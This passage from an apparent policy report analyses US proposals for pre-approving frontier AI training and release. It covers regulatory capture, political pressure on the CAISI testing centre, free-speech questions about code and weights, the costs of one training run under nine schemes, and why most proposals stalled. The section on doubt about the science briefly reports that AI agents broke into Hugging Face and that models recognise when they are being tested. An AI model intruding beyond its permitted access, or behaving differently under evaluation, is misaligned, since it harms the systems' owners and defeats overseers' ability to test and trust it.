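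A high threshold leaves two other problems. First, a company that is catching up with the leaders becomes subject to the rule just as it starts to threaten them, and it has no compliance department and no record with the regulator. Second, Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* argues that licensing only the efforts above a certain scale is not enough. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047.

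Research on drug approval gives some support to the worry that pre-approval favors incumbents. Carpenter argued in a 2004 model that a regulator can end up protecting established producers without being captured, because it learns about products over time and responds to political pressure. A later paper by Carpenter and colleagues on FDA reviews found that the first drugs to enter a market tended to do better with the agency than those that followed. Data on ordinary business permits point the same way. In 2002 Simeon Djankov and three colleagues compared the rules for starting a company in 85 countries and found that heavier rules went with more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but not with better products. Those rules mostly concern paperwork, however, so the study has little bearing on how well a safety test works.

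Carpenter and Ezell see an advantage in a concentrated industry. A regulator can watch five companies far more easily than five hundred, and big companies can afford staff to answer its questions. But each company also becomes so important that the regulator hesitates to punish it, which makes capture more likely. A drafter could reduce that risk by publishing the criteria for approval, charging fees in proportion to revenue and giving applicants a fixed deadline, so that a newcomer does not need connections in the agency.

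Developers could also move abroad to avoid strict rules. European drug rules were looser than American ones for decades, but Europe then tightened its rules towards the American standard. This is only modest reassurance, because an AI laboratory can probably move more easily than a drug company can give up American patients.

### Political pressure on the testers

So far, the clearest threat to CAISI's independence has come from the White House. In April officials removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been running the centre.

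In June administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the president's order on testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI resume publishing its research where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The centre's site lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, but outsiders know little about what the centre has found in American models.

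In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought the change might bring the centre more influence and money, while others feared that officials would soften or hide its findings to suit the industry.

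When Anthropic's models were suspended in June, the government had competent testers but did not have to act on their findings. Transformer reports that CAISI appears to have tested the model days before Lutnick's letter, but that its work had little influence and that the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

A larger budget would not protect the agency from political pressure, but a statute could give the director a fixed term, require the agency to publish at least a summary of each decision, and forbid any refusal without a technical finding from the agency. Without such protections, whoever controls the White House could use licensing to reward some companies and punish others. Opponents of pre-approval have good reason to raise this risk, and the events of 2026 have strengthened their case.

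### Code, weights and prior restraint

American courts are particularly hostile to prior restraint, which means stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court threw out an order that had shut down a newspaper. In 1971 it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's national security objections. A developer could argue that code and weights are speech too, and that requiring approval to publish them is like licensing printing presses.

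A developer challenging pre-approval on free-speech grounds would rely most on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The government classed the program as a weapon and demanded an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licence rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and no final ruling followed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

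The government would rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that code is speech but held that the government can regulate what code does if the rule does not target the ideas the code expresses and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

Model weights look less like speech than Bernstein's program did, because people write and read source code, but nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. The Bernstein panel limited its ruling to source code and took no position on versions of a program that only a machine can use. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who also analysed the June directive, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

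Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is a harder question, because people read them. In 2023 Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that it generally does, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib, another law professor, replied that the outputs are not anyone's protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's words as speech.

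*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines licensing directly and concludes that the First Amendment may give models and their outputs some protection but that this "does not foreclose regulation". That seems right, though the First Amendment risk varies greatly with the design. A training permit has the least to do with speech because it restricts the use of computers, while a ban on publishing weights is the easiest to challenge.

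Whether a refusal survives a free speech challenge would also depend on the reason for it. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid expert advice to terrorist groups, even though the advice was speech. That decision would give some support to refusing approval because a model gives usable help with a nerve agent. The Chinese rules allow refusal because a model repeats false political claims, but a US refusal on that ground would almost certainly fail.

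In a close case, a court's decision could depend on the approval procedure. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's system for approving films. It held that a censor must decide within a short fixed time, go to court itself to defend a refusal, and get a quick ruling from a judge. Courts require less of permits unrelated to content, but even those need clear standards. A law drafted to meet the stricter test would satisfy both.

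Anthropic's draft comes closest, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model. Romney's bill could keep a refused developer in appeals inside the Commerce Department for months before any judge saw the case. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill sets a shorter deadline, but its loose scoring gives officials the open discretion that judges distrust. The Sanders–Casar pause has no end date, so it would be very hard to defend if it stopped anyone from publishing weights.

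*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* expects challenges under other laws too. Since 2024, federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to grant a licensing power in plain terms. The paper also finds that due process requires the government to define when a developer gains a legal interest in its model. A company that already has that interest can demand notice and a hearing before officials take the model away, while a company that has only applied for permission may have a weaker claim. A statute should settle whether the interest begins when training ends, when officials approve the model or when the first customer uses it.

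## Taking one training run through every scheme

Suppose an American company plans to train a new general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company is worth well over $1 billion and already sells an older frontier model. Over the past three years it has earned more than $5 billion and spent more than $10 billion on AI. It wants to start training on 1 January 2027 and release the model on 30 June. Nine schemes would treat this plan very differently if each were in force and had a working office. Day 0 is the day training starts, and negative numbers count the days before it.

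### The length and price of the run

The company has 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the training. Each delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour.

- **Speed:** 100,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- **Length:** 3 × 10^26 ÷ 4 × 10^19 = 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days
- **Cost per day:** 100,000 × 24 × $2.50 = $6 million
- **Total cost:** 86.8 × $6 million = about $520 million

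The assumed speed, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak, is realistic. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and 30.8 million H100-hours, which is 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. Cloud companies rented out H100s for roughly $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. Each 50-cent change in the hourly price changes the daily cost by $1.2 million and the total by about $104 million.

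Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent. If one did twice the useful work for $4 an hour, the run would take 43 days and its cost would fall to about $417 million, but the cost of each idle day would rise to $9.6 million.

The run passes 10^26 operations after about 29 days, when the company has spent $174 million. Several bills cover only a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so the powers they grant may not begin until then.

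### Filings before day 0

Only two of the nine schemes have an official decide on this run before it starts.

A review modeled on HHS's pathogen process would need a statute, because the company is not asking for a grant. The company would file its plan for the run, an analysis of the risks and benefits, and a plan for reducing the risks. If the law copied the 90-day target in the 2026 pathogen policy, these would be due by day −90. A panel from several fields would then advise the agency, which could refuse the run or attach conditions. The first dispute would be over whether the run needs review. The company could argue that nobody can "reasonably anticipate" a dangerous ability from a run of this size, since the company already sells a frontier model that has caused no disaster. It would find it much harder to avoid review under the newer test of "a non-trivial likelihood."

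Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, the company would apply for hardware and training permits by day −60, and three officials would decide. The company could instead claim that its model belongs in the middle tier, but a high benchmark score on day 60 would then stop the run with 27 days left. The officials could take up to 60 days to decide, and the idle chips would cost up to $360 million, more than two-thirds of the price of the whole run. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2025 version, the run could apparently start without a decision.

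Under Rep. Pramila Jayapal's framework, the company would need a charter, and because it is worth over $1 billion, the charter would come from Congress. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) describes the charter as a "mandatory price of entry". The company would file nothing about this run. The charter would last ten years, so at three large runs a year it would cover about 30. A company that "put the public in danger" could lose the right to operate, so officials could perhaps stop a run by closing the company.

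Two schemes would require the company to file paperwork but not to wait for approval. Under the 2024 senators' framework, the company would have to notify the oversight body before training, and notice the day before would be enough. The body might already know about the chips, because the framework would require suppliers to report large sales or rentals. AGORA's copy of the framework gives no reporting threshold of its own, but the threshold might be the one in Biden's order, 10^20 operations a second. At peak, 100,000 H100s reach just under that figure in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice it in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic, so a drafter who uses such a threshold should specify the precision.

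Under SB 1047, the company would have needed its security, shutdown plan and safety protocol in place by day 0, and would have had to send a redacted copy of the protocol to the state Attorney General. No official would have had to approve the protocol. If the company had not written one, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to order it to comply, but only after learning of the omission, which might not have happened in time.

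The FRONTIER Act would require a current registration, which the company would already have because of its older model. The Commerce Department could not refuse to renew it.

### Could the Commerce Department stop the run early?

The FRONTIER Act's emergency order covers the "development" of a frontier model, but the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a strict reading, the Secretary of Commerce could not restrict this training run until about day 29.

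The Secretary could argue that development includes preparation, and that the bill covers "impending" risks. The argument is weak, but it might work anyway because courts could not normally review a provisional order before a final one. The chips could then sit idle for the full 45 days, at a cost of $270 million.

A second route is clearer, because an emergency order normally extends to later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. If the company's older model were under such an order and had written much of the new training data, the order would cover the new run from its first step, and the company would have to replace the data.

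The company could apply to have an order lifted, and the Secretary would have to answer within 14 days. That wait would cost $84 million if the chips sat idle. The order would have to state what would end it, so the company would know what to fix. A provisional order followed by one final order could idle the cluster for 135 days, at a cost of $810 million.

### Officials who wait for the finished model

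S. 2938 would only require the company to take part in the Energy Department's tests and hand over material on request, with no filing date. This duty might not begin until about day 29, and the department could not refuse the run or the release.

Refusing to hand over material could still cost the company far more than the bill's fine. S. 2938 forbids a "person" to deploy an advanced system unless that person is meeting the bill's requirements. Read literally, this means that a company withholding material about its new model could not release any other advanced system either, and might have to stop selling access to its older one. The sponsors may not have intended that result, but it would give the department much more influence over the run than the fine does.

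The June 2026 order requires no filing. If the company volunteered the model for testing and planned to give it to trusted partners on day 180, the government's 30 days of access would begin on about day 150. The company would still decide when to release the model.

The order leaves other powers in place, and one of them, export control, might affect training. The June export-control letter to Anthropic also barred the company's foreign employees from using its models. A similar letter about the weights of a model in training could take many of this company's engineers off the project, even if it never mentioned the training run. The legal basis would be stronger than it was for online access, because an engineer can receive the weights. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) still objects to the government using powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and wants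 Congress to fix the problem.

Before release, the senators' framework would require federal approval for any covered model, and Jayapal's would require it for high-risk systems. Under the senators' framework, the government would review only safeguards against four risks and could limit who gets the model. Under Jayapal's, it would test the system in government facilities. Her office also promises "round-the-clock federal oversight" and a "government-controlled kill switch", according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. Inspectors might therefore be present on day 0 and able to shut systems down, but her framework gives no standard for judging a planned run.

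### A new model and last year's revenue

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could act only after a covered incident, so the Act would not stop the run before it began. The bill might not cover the new model even after release.

To be covered, a company must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. In the U.S. Congress text, "such technology" follows "a covered technology" and most naturally means the same system. Broadband Breakfast also reads the test as revenue from the particular system. On that reading, the company would be covered for its older model but not for the new one.

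The new model would go on sale on 30 June 2027. If it earned $500 million by the end of December, which would take sales of about $1 billion a year from the first day, the bill would cover it from 1 January 2028. If it earned $400 million in 2027 and more than $500 million in 2028, the bill would cover it from January 2029, 18 months after release. Developers often replace their best model sooner than that, so Homeland Security might never have power over a company's newest model while it was the newest.

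On a broader reading, "such technology" means all the company's expensive systems together. The older model's sales would then make the company a covered entity, and the new model would count once its computing power had cost more than $100 million, after about 17 days of training. The department could adopt this reading by rule, or the sponsors could settle the question by counting revenue "from all covered technologies".

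### What a delay costs

If a 30-day hold before training idles the whole cluster, it costs $180 million. A 90-day hold costs $540 million, slightly more than the training run.

These are upper limits, because a company can give its chips other work, such as serving customers or running smaller experiments, and can apply while the previous run is still going. A fixed 60-day deadline might therefore cost almost nothing if the company files 60 days before the planned start date and the plan doesn't change, but developers often alter a design shortly before they start. A drafter could let the company make small changes without restarting the clock and define in advance which changes count as small.

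A hold before release costs the company sales but doesn't idle its training hardware, because it can start its next run. If the new model would add $500 million a year in revenue, a 90-day hold costs about $123 million and a 30-day hold about $41 million. The loss matches the $6 million a day cost of an idle cluster only if the model would add about $2.2 billion a year. The company could also use the model internally during the hold, which would reduce the loss but leave the risks of internal use.

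The table compares the longest delay before training with the heaviest penalty under each scheme. The delay costs assume that the chips sit idle during the delay.

| Scheme | Longest hold before training | Cost of the hold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3CO-style review | 90 days, if the law copied the 2026 target | $540 million | Loss of the grant; an AI law would need its own penalty |
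| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | 60 days, or longer if officials ask for revisions | $360 million | 25 years in prison |
| Senators' 2024 framework | None | None | None given |
| S. 2938 | None | None | At least $1 million a day, with no upper limit |
| SB 1047 | None | None | $52 million, then $156 million for later violations |
| June 2026 order | None | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | None normally; 45 days under a disputed provisional order | $270 million | $10 million a day and 10 years in prison |
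| AI Kill Switch Act | None | None | $20 million a day |
| Jayapal's framework | No limit on the wait for a charter | $6 million a day | Loss of the charter |

A fine alone will not make a company wait if paying it is cheaper than waiting. For this cluster, the fine has to exceed $6 million a day. The fines for violating emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act exceed that amount. The $1 million minimum fine in S. 2938 does not, though a court could set a higher one, and the bill's ban on releases would probably matter more. The Kill Switch Act's ordinary fine, for a company that has not built the required shutdown controls, is at most $2 million a day.

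Fixed fines also deter less as clusters grow. With 500,000 of the faster chips at $4 an hour, an idle day would cost $48 million, so even the $20 million fine would cost less than stopping. SB 1047 solved this problem by tying its penalty to the cost of computing power, but the penalty for a first violation would be less than the cost of nine days of this run, and it would apply only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat. A drafter could combine the two methods by fining a company twice its cluster's daily running cost for each day it defies an order.

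Prison terms work differently because executives must serve them personally. Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, training a model after an application was refused could bring up to 25 years in prison. But anyone who started without applying might face a year at most, and the company would save up to $360 million by not waiting.

### Scoring the schemes

The table applies the five questions from the pathogen process to each scheme's most relevant decision. A yes is worth one point and a partial answer half a point. "Before the work" means before the first step of training.

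| Scheme and decision | One experiment? | Before the work? | Outside judge? | Benefits and safer alternatives? | Can refuse or attach conditions? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3CO-style review: funding | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | 4.5 |
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill: training permit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Senators' 2024 framework: release licence | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2.5 |
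| Jayapal's framework: release approval | Partly | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2.5 |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | 2.5 |
| AI Kill Switch Act: shutdown order | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | 2 |
| S. 2938: government tests | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | 1.5 |
| SB 1047: safety protocol | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | 1.5 |
| June 2026 order: voluntary tests | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | 1 |

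Several of these scores are debatable:

- **P3CO-style review.** The HHS group could formally only advise, but the department as a whole could withhold the money, so the last answer is yes. The review gets half a point for independence because the group sat in the same department as the funder.
- **One experiment.** A scheme that judges a finished model gets half a point, because it looks at the result of one training run and not at the plan for it.
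- **SB 1047.** The company would have written a protocol for this model before training, but nobody outside would have had to review it then. The yearly audit would have come later, so it does not count as an outside judgement of the run.
- **FRONTIER Act.** A private verifier would compare a model's benefits with its catastrophic risk, which earns half a point, but it could not block the model and would not have to look for a safer alternative. The Secretary could block the model, but only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.
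- **June 2026 order.** The score reflects the order's text. If it reflected the GPT-5.6 preview, when officials vetted each customer, the last answer would be partly or even yes.
- **Jayapal's framework.** Scoring the charter instead of the release approval would turn the second answer into a yes and the first into a no, for a total of three points. But Congress would earn them without looking at this run.

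The total is therefore only a rough guide. A scheme counts as experiment-level review only if the answer to both of the first two questions is yes. Apart from the pathogen process, only the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill meets that condition. It comes closest by a wide margin, though the Center has since replaced it.

The fourth question is missing, and it is harder to apply to a commercial model than to a virus. A virologist proposes an experiment to answer a question, so a reviewer can ask whether a safer experiment would answer it too. This company wants a better product, so a reviewer could ask whether a smaller run would do. A run of 10^26 operations would take 29 days and cost a third as much. The company would reply that the smaller model would sell badly against its rivals, and the reviewer would need a rule on whether better sales count as a benefit to society or only to the company.

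Other alternatives would be easier to judge. The company could leave detailed laboratory protocols for dangerous pathogens out of the training data, keep the model off the internet throughout the run, or pause for tests at fixed points. A law could require an applicant to explain why it rejected each of these. The reviewer would need to understand training methods, but not to decide how good the company's product should be.

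## Why most proposals stalled

No American legislature has required frontier developers to wait for an official's approval. Of the nine schemes in the worked example, only the June 2026 order is in force, and participation is voluntary. The usual explanations are industry lobbying, fear of losing to China, doubts about the science, the dispute over state law, Congress's committees and the departure of sponsors. Dates and votes support some of these much better than others.

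### OpenAI asked for a licence, then opposed one

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". His proposal combined a developer licence with model approval. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, the agency could revoke the licence, a model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, and independent experts would audit it. Altman said he meant this for future, much more powerful systems and did not think the models of 2023 needed a licence.

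At the same hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, also supported an agency that could grant and revoke licences, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus proposed a safety review like the FDA's. Only IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed a new agency, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. Microsoft published its own licensing proposal later that month.

Two years later Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous", and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed that pre-approval would slow innovation. Altman's explanation (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*) was mostly about training data, data centers and chip factories, which a rule on approving finished models would not affect. He told another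 senator that self-regulation was not enough, but said he had become more afraid of rules going too far.

In June 2026, Sam Altman asked Congress to reject any requirement for federal sign-off before release and to spend more on testing at the Commerce Department, according to people familiar with his message quoted in The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. OpenAI's written proposal that week would have required federal evaluation of the most capable models before release without letting regulators decide whether a company could deploy them, as CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026) reported. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 works in much the same way.

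OpenAI's position moved again on 9 September, when its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. The rules included common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal. OpenAI had dropped its resistance to binding rules, but it still did not call for licensing. Lehane also wanted governments to agree on "when and how development should slow or stop", but he did not propose giving an official the power to stop it.

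### What lobbying and campaign money can explain

Lobbying poorly explains why the licensing proposals of 2023 stalled. The best-known developer had asked for licensing, a senior Republican agreed, and Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for it in September but never produced a bill. IBM did lobby against licensing, arguing that courts should instead hold companies liable for harm. It spent $5.6 million on lobbying Congress in 2023, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, but that covered many issues besides AI.

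The big campaign money came later. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. By then the 2023 framework was almost two years old and Romney's bill had lapsed. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress in November.

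Money may have influenced outcomes in ways that are harder to see, because when leaders never schedule a bill, there is no vote to compare with donations. Lobbying is easiest to trace where a single governor or president made the decision. Newsom vetoed a bill that OpenAI and investors had opposed, and Trump cancelled his May 2026 signing after executives reportedly called him.

### The state laws that passed

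Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The state Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), compared with 30 to 9 on the earlier bill. Support among senators had hardly changed, so the outcomes differed because of what the governor was willing to sign.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's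 SB 53*). The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

SB 53 omits SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, its requirements before training, and its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

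SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold that Newsom objected to in SB 1047, so that objection does not explain the change. He was evidently willing to accept the threshold when it triggered disclosure requirements.

New York's RAISE Act was weakened more. The version legislators passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite dropped the release ban and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California, and large ones must register with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

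Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in spring 2026. Like the other two, it centers on a safety framework that the developer writes and publishes.

None of the three laws requires government pre-approval. Even the release ban that New York dropped would have left the developer to judge its own model, as SB 1047 did. OpenAI's support for the laws is further evidence that they don't amount to pre-approval. In the same week that Altman was lobbying against federal sign-off, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) presented all three as the basis for a federal law.

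In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. But in late August 2026 it asked California to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported, and by September Lehane was promoting what he called "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar laws that Congress later makes national. If Congress copied these state laws, the result would be a national disclosure law with no approval step. A drafter who wants pre-approval therefore can't count on the spread of state laws to achieve it.

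### Fear of losing to China

At the May 2025 hearing, titled "Winning the AI Race", Cruz named California's SB 1047 and the European Union as examples of the approach he feared. Neither requires an official to approve a model. Cruz also said SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but both houses of the state legislature had passed it. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style pre-approval. He was probably right about his committee, since Romney's bill had lapsed in January and S. 2938 would not be introduced for another four months.

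China is a difficult example for opponents of approval, because Chinese officials test public chatbots before launch and can hold them back. A defender of Cruz's position could answer that the Chinese rules don't cover training or internal research, and that an American training permit might cause longer delays. This is a fair argument against a training permit but a weaker one against approval before release.

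The China argument has mattered most to Trump, who gave it as his reason for cancelling the May 2026 signing. It mattered less to Graham, who told Altman in 2023 that the United States would never get AI regulation right without dealing with China, but still wanted licences.

### Doubt about the science

In 2023 many senators were unsure what they would be regulating. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might regulate it badly anyway. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not imagine what kind of licensing scheme would work. A year later Representative Ted Lieu told Roll Call that he and his colleagues were still gathering data on how a model might help someone make a weapon.

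This explains a good deal about 2023 and 2024, but much less about 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos had found old flaws in widely used software and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Although the evidence of danger was stronger, most of the new bills did not adopt licences. They relied on audits, incident reports and emergency orders, which require less confidence in pre-release tests. The remaining doubt is mainly whether officials can judge a model in advance, and lawmakers have good reason to take it seriously because models can recognise when they are being tested.

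### What the polls asked

Polls show that Americans want more caution, but few of them ask whether an official should approve a model.

- **Speed against rules, 2025.** Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules.
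- **Superhuman AI, 2025.** In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be made until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be made. The institute campaigns for restrictions.
- **Pace, September 2026.** An AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
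- **Voting, November 2026.** In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, Crowell & Moring reports.

The Future of Life Institute's question comes closest to pre-approval, but it concerns a kind of AI that does not yet exist and does not specify who would check the proof. The exit poll combines AI with data centers, so it does not distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from those worried about rogue agents. Where people could vote on a rule directly, they passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, which are buildings that voters can see.

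Broad support has little effect until a politician loses an election over the issue. The 2026 midterms were the first federal election in which AI was a major issue, and the winners do not take office until January 2027.

### Committees and departing sponsors

Committee jurisdiction best explains why S. 2938 stalled. Hawley and Blumenthal led a Judiciary subcommittee, but their bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. A chairman largely controls which bills get a vote, and Cruz had made clear a few months earlier that he opposed prior approval.

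In 2024 the Senate's leaders had a chance to settle who was responsible for AI, but Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, after months of private briefings with executives and experts, published a road map in which he told the existing committees to write bills through their normal processes. Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year because Congress moves "as slow as molasses".

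Committees were only part of the reason AI bills stalled. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but by 17 September none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They were waiting for House leaders.

Romney's retirement does not fully explain why his bill stalled. Four of its five sponsors were still in the Senate in January 2025 and could have reintroduced it, but none appears to have done so. Republicans had just taken control of the Senate, and the new president wanted fewer rules, so Jerry Moran, the remaining Republican sponsor, would have had to push the bill against his own party.

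### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the main obstacle to the FRONTIER Act. A federal floor would let states add stricter rules, such as a training permit, on the subjects the law covers, while a federal ceiling would not. The choice matters for pre-approval because a ceiling could prevent states from requiring permits even if the federal law did not require them.

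Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would preempt state laws. LawAI recounts that Lori Trahan agreed, and wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had motivated her. Roll Call (2026) reported that their June 2026 draft would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years, and that Trahan drew considerable criticism for this provision. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft's wording could have covered the three state frontier laws.

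Trahan's November revision would make the FRONTIER Act a floor, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. Understandably, developers prefer one set of rules to fifty, and states see no reason to give up their laws for a federal law that hasn't been passed.

Preemption does little to explain the earlier failures. Romney's bill, for example, ran out of time long before a fight over state law could have stopped it. But the dispute over preemption began before the FRONTIER Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so preempting state laws without setting strong federal rules has little support.

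### The new Congress

In January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to hold hearings and pass bills in the House, but they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump still resists anything that might slow the industry.

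Democrats will also hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and have gained full control of six more state governments. They may therefore be less willing to accept a ceiling than they were in June. New rules may again be most likely to come from the states.

On 4 December the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on the core ideas for a final law. They had not agreed on preemption or on whether to create a Senate committee for AI. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a House select panel on AI because it would take work from them. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee.

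The leading proposals on AP's list were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules, with some support for a kill switch. None of these would require an official to approve a model before training or release. Outside Congress, a new group, Irreplaceable, began a seven-figure campaign that week to halt all frontier development. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, saw "real dealmaking potential". Her optimism seems reasonable for audits, which OpenAI now supports too.

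### Which explanation fits which proposal

| Proposal | Best explanation | Explanation that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal licence, 2023 | Senators did not know how to turn it into a workable law | Industry opposition, since OpenAI and Microsoft wanted licences |
| Romney's bill, 2024 | It had fifteen days, and no remaining sponsor revived it | Preemption |
| SB 1047, 2024 | One governor's veto, after heavy industry opposition | Weak support in the legislature |
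| S. 2938, 2025 | A hostile committee chairman, then a rival bill | Departing sponsors, since both stayed |
| May 2026 order | Executives' appeals to the president, and his concern about China | Doubt that the danger was real |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Preemption and the House calendar | United industry opposition |

Jayapal's framework and the Sanders–Casar bill are too new to count as stalled.
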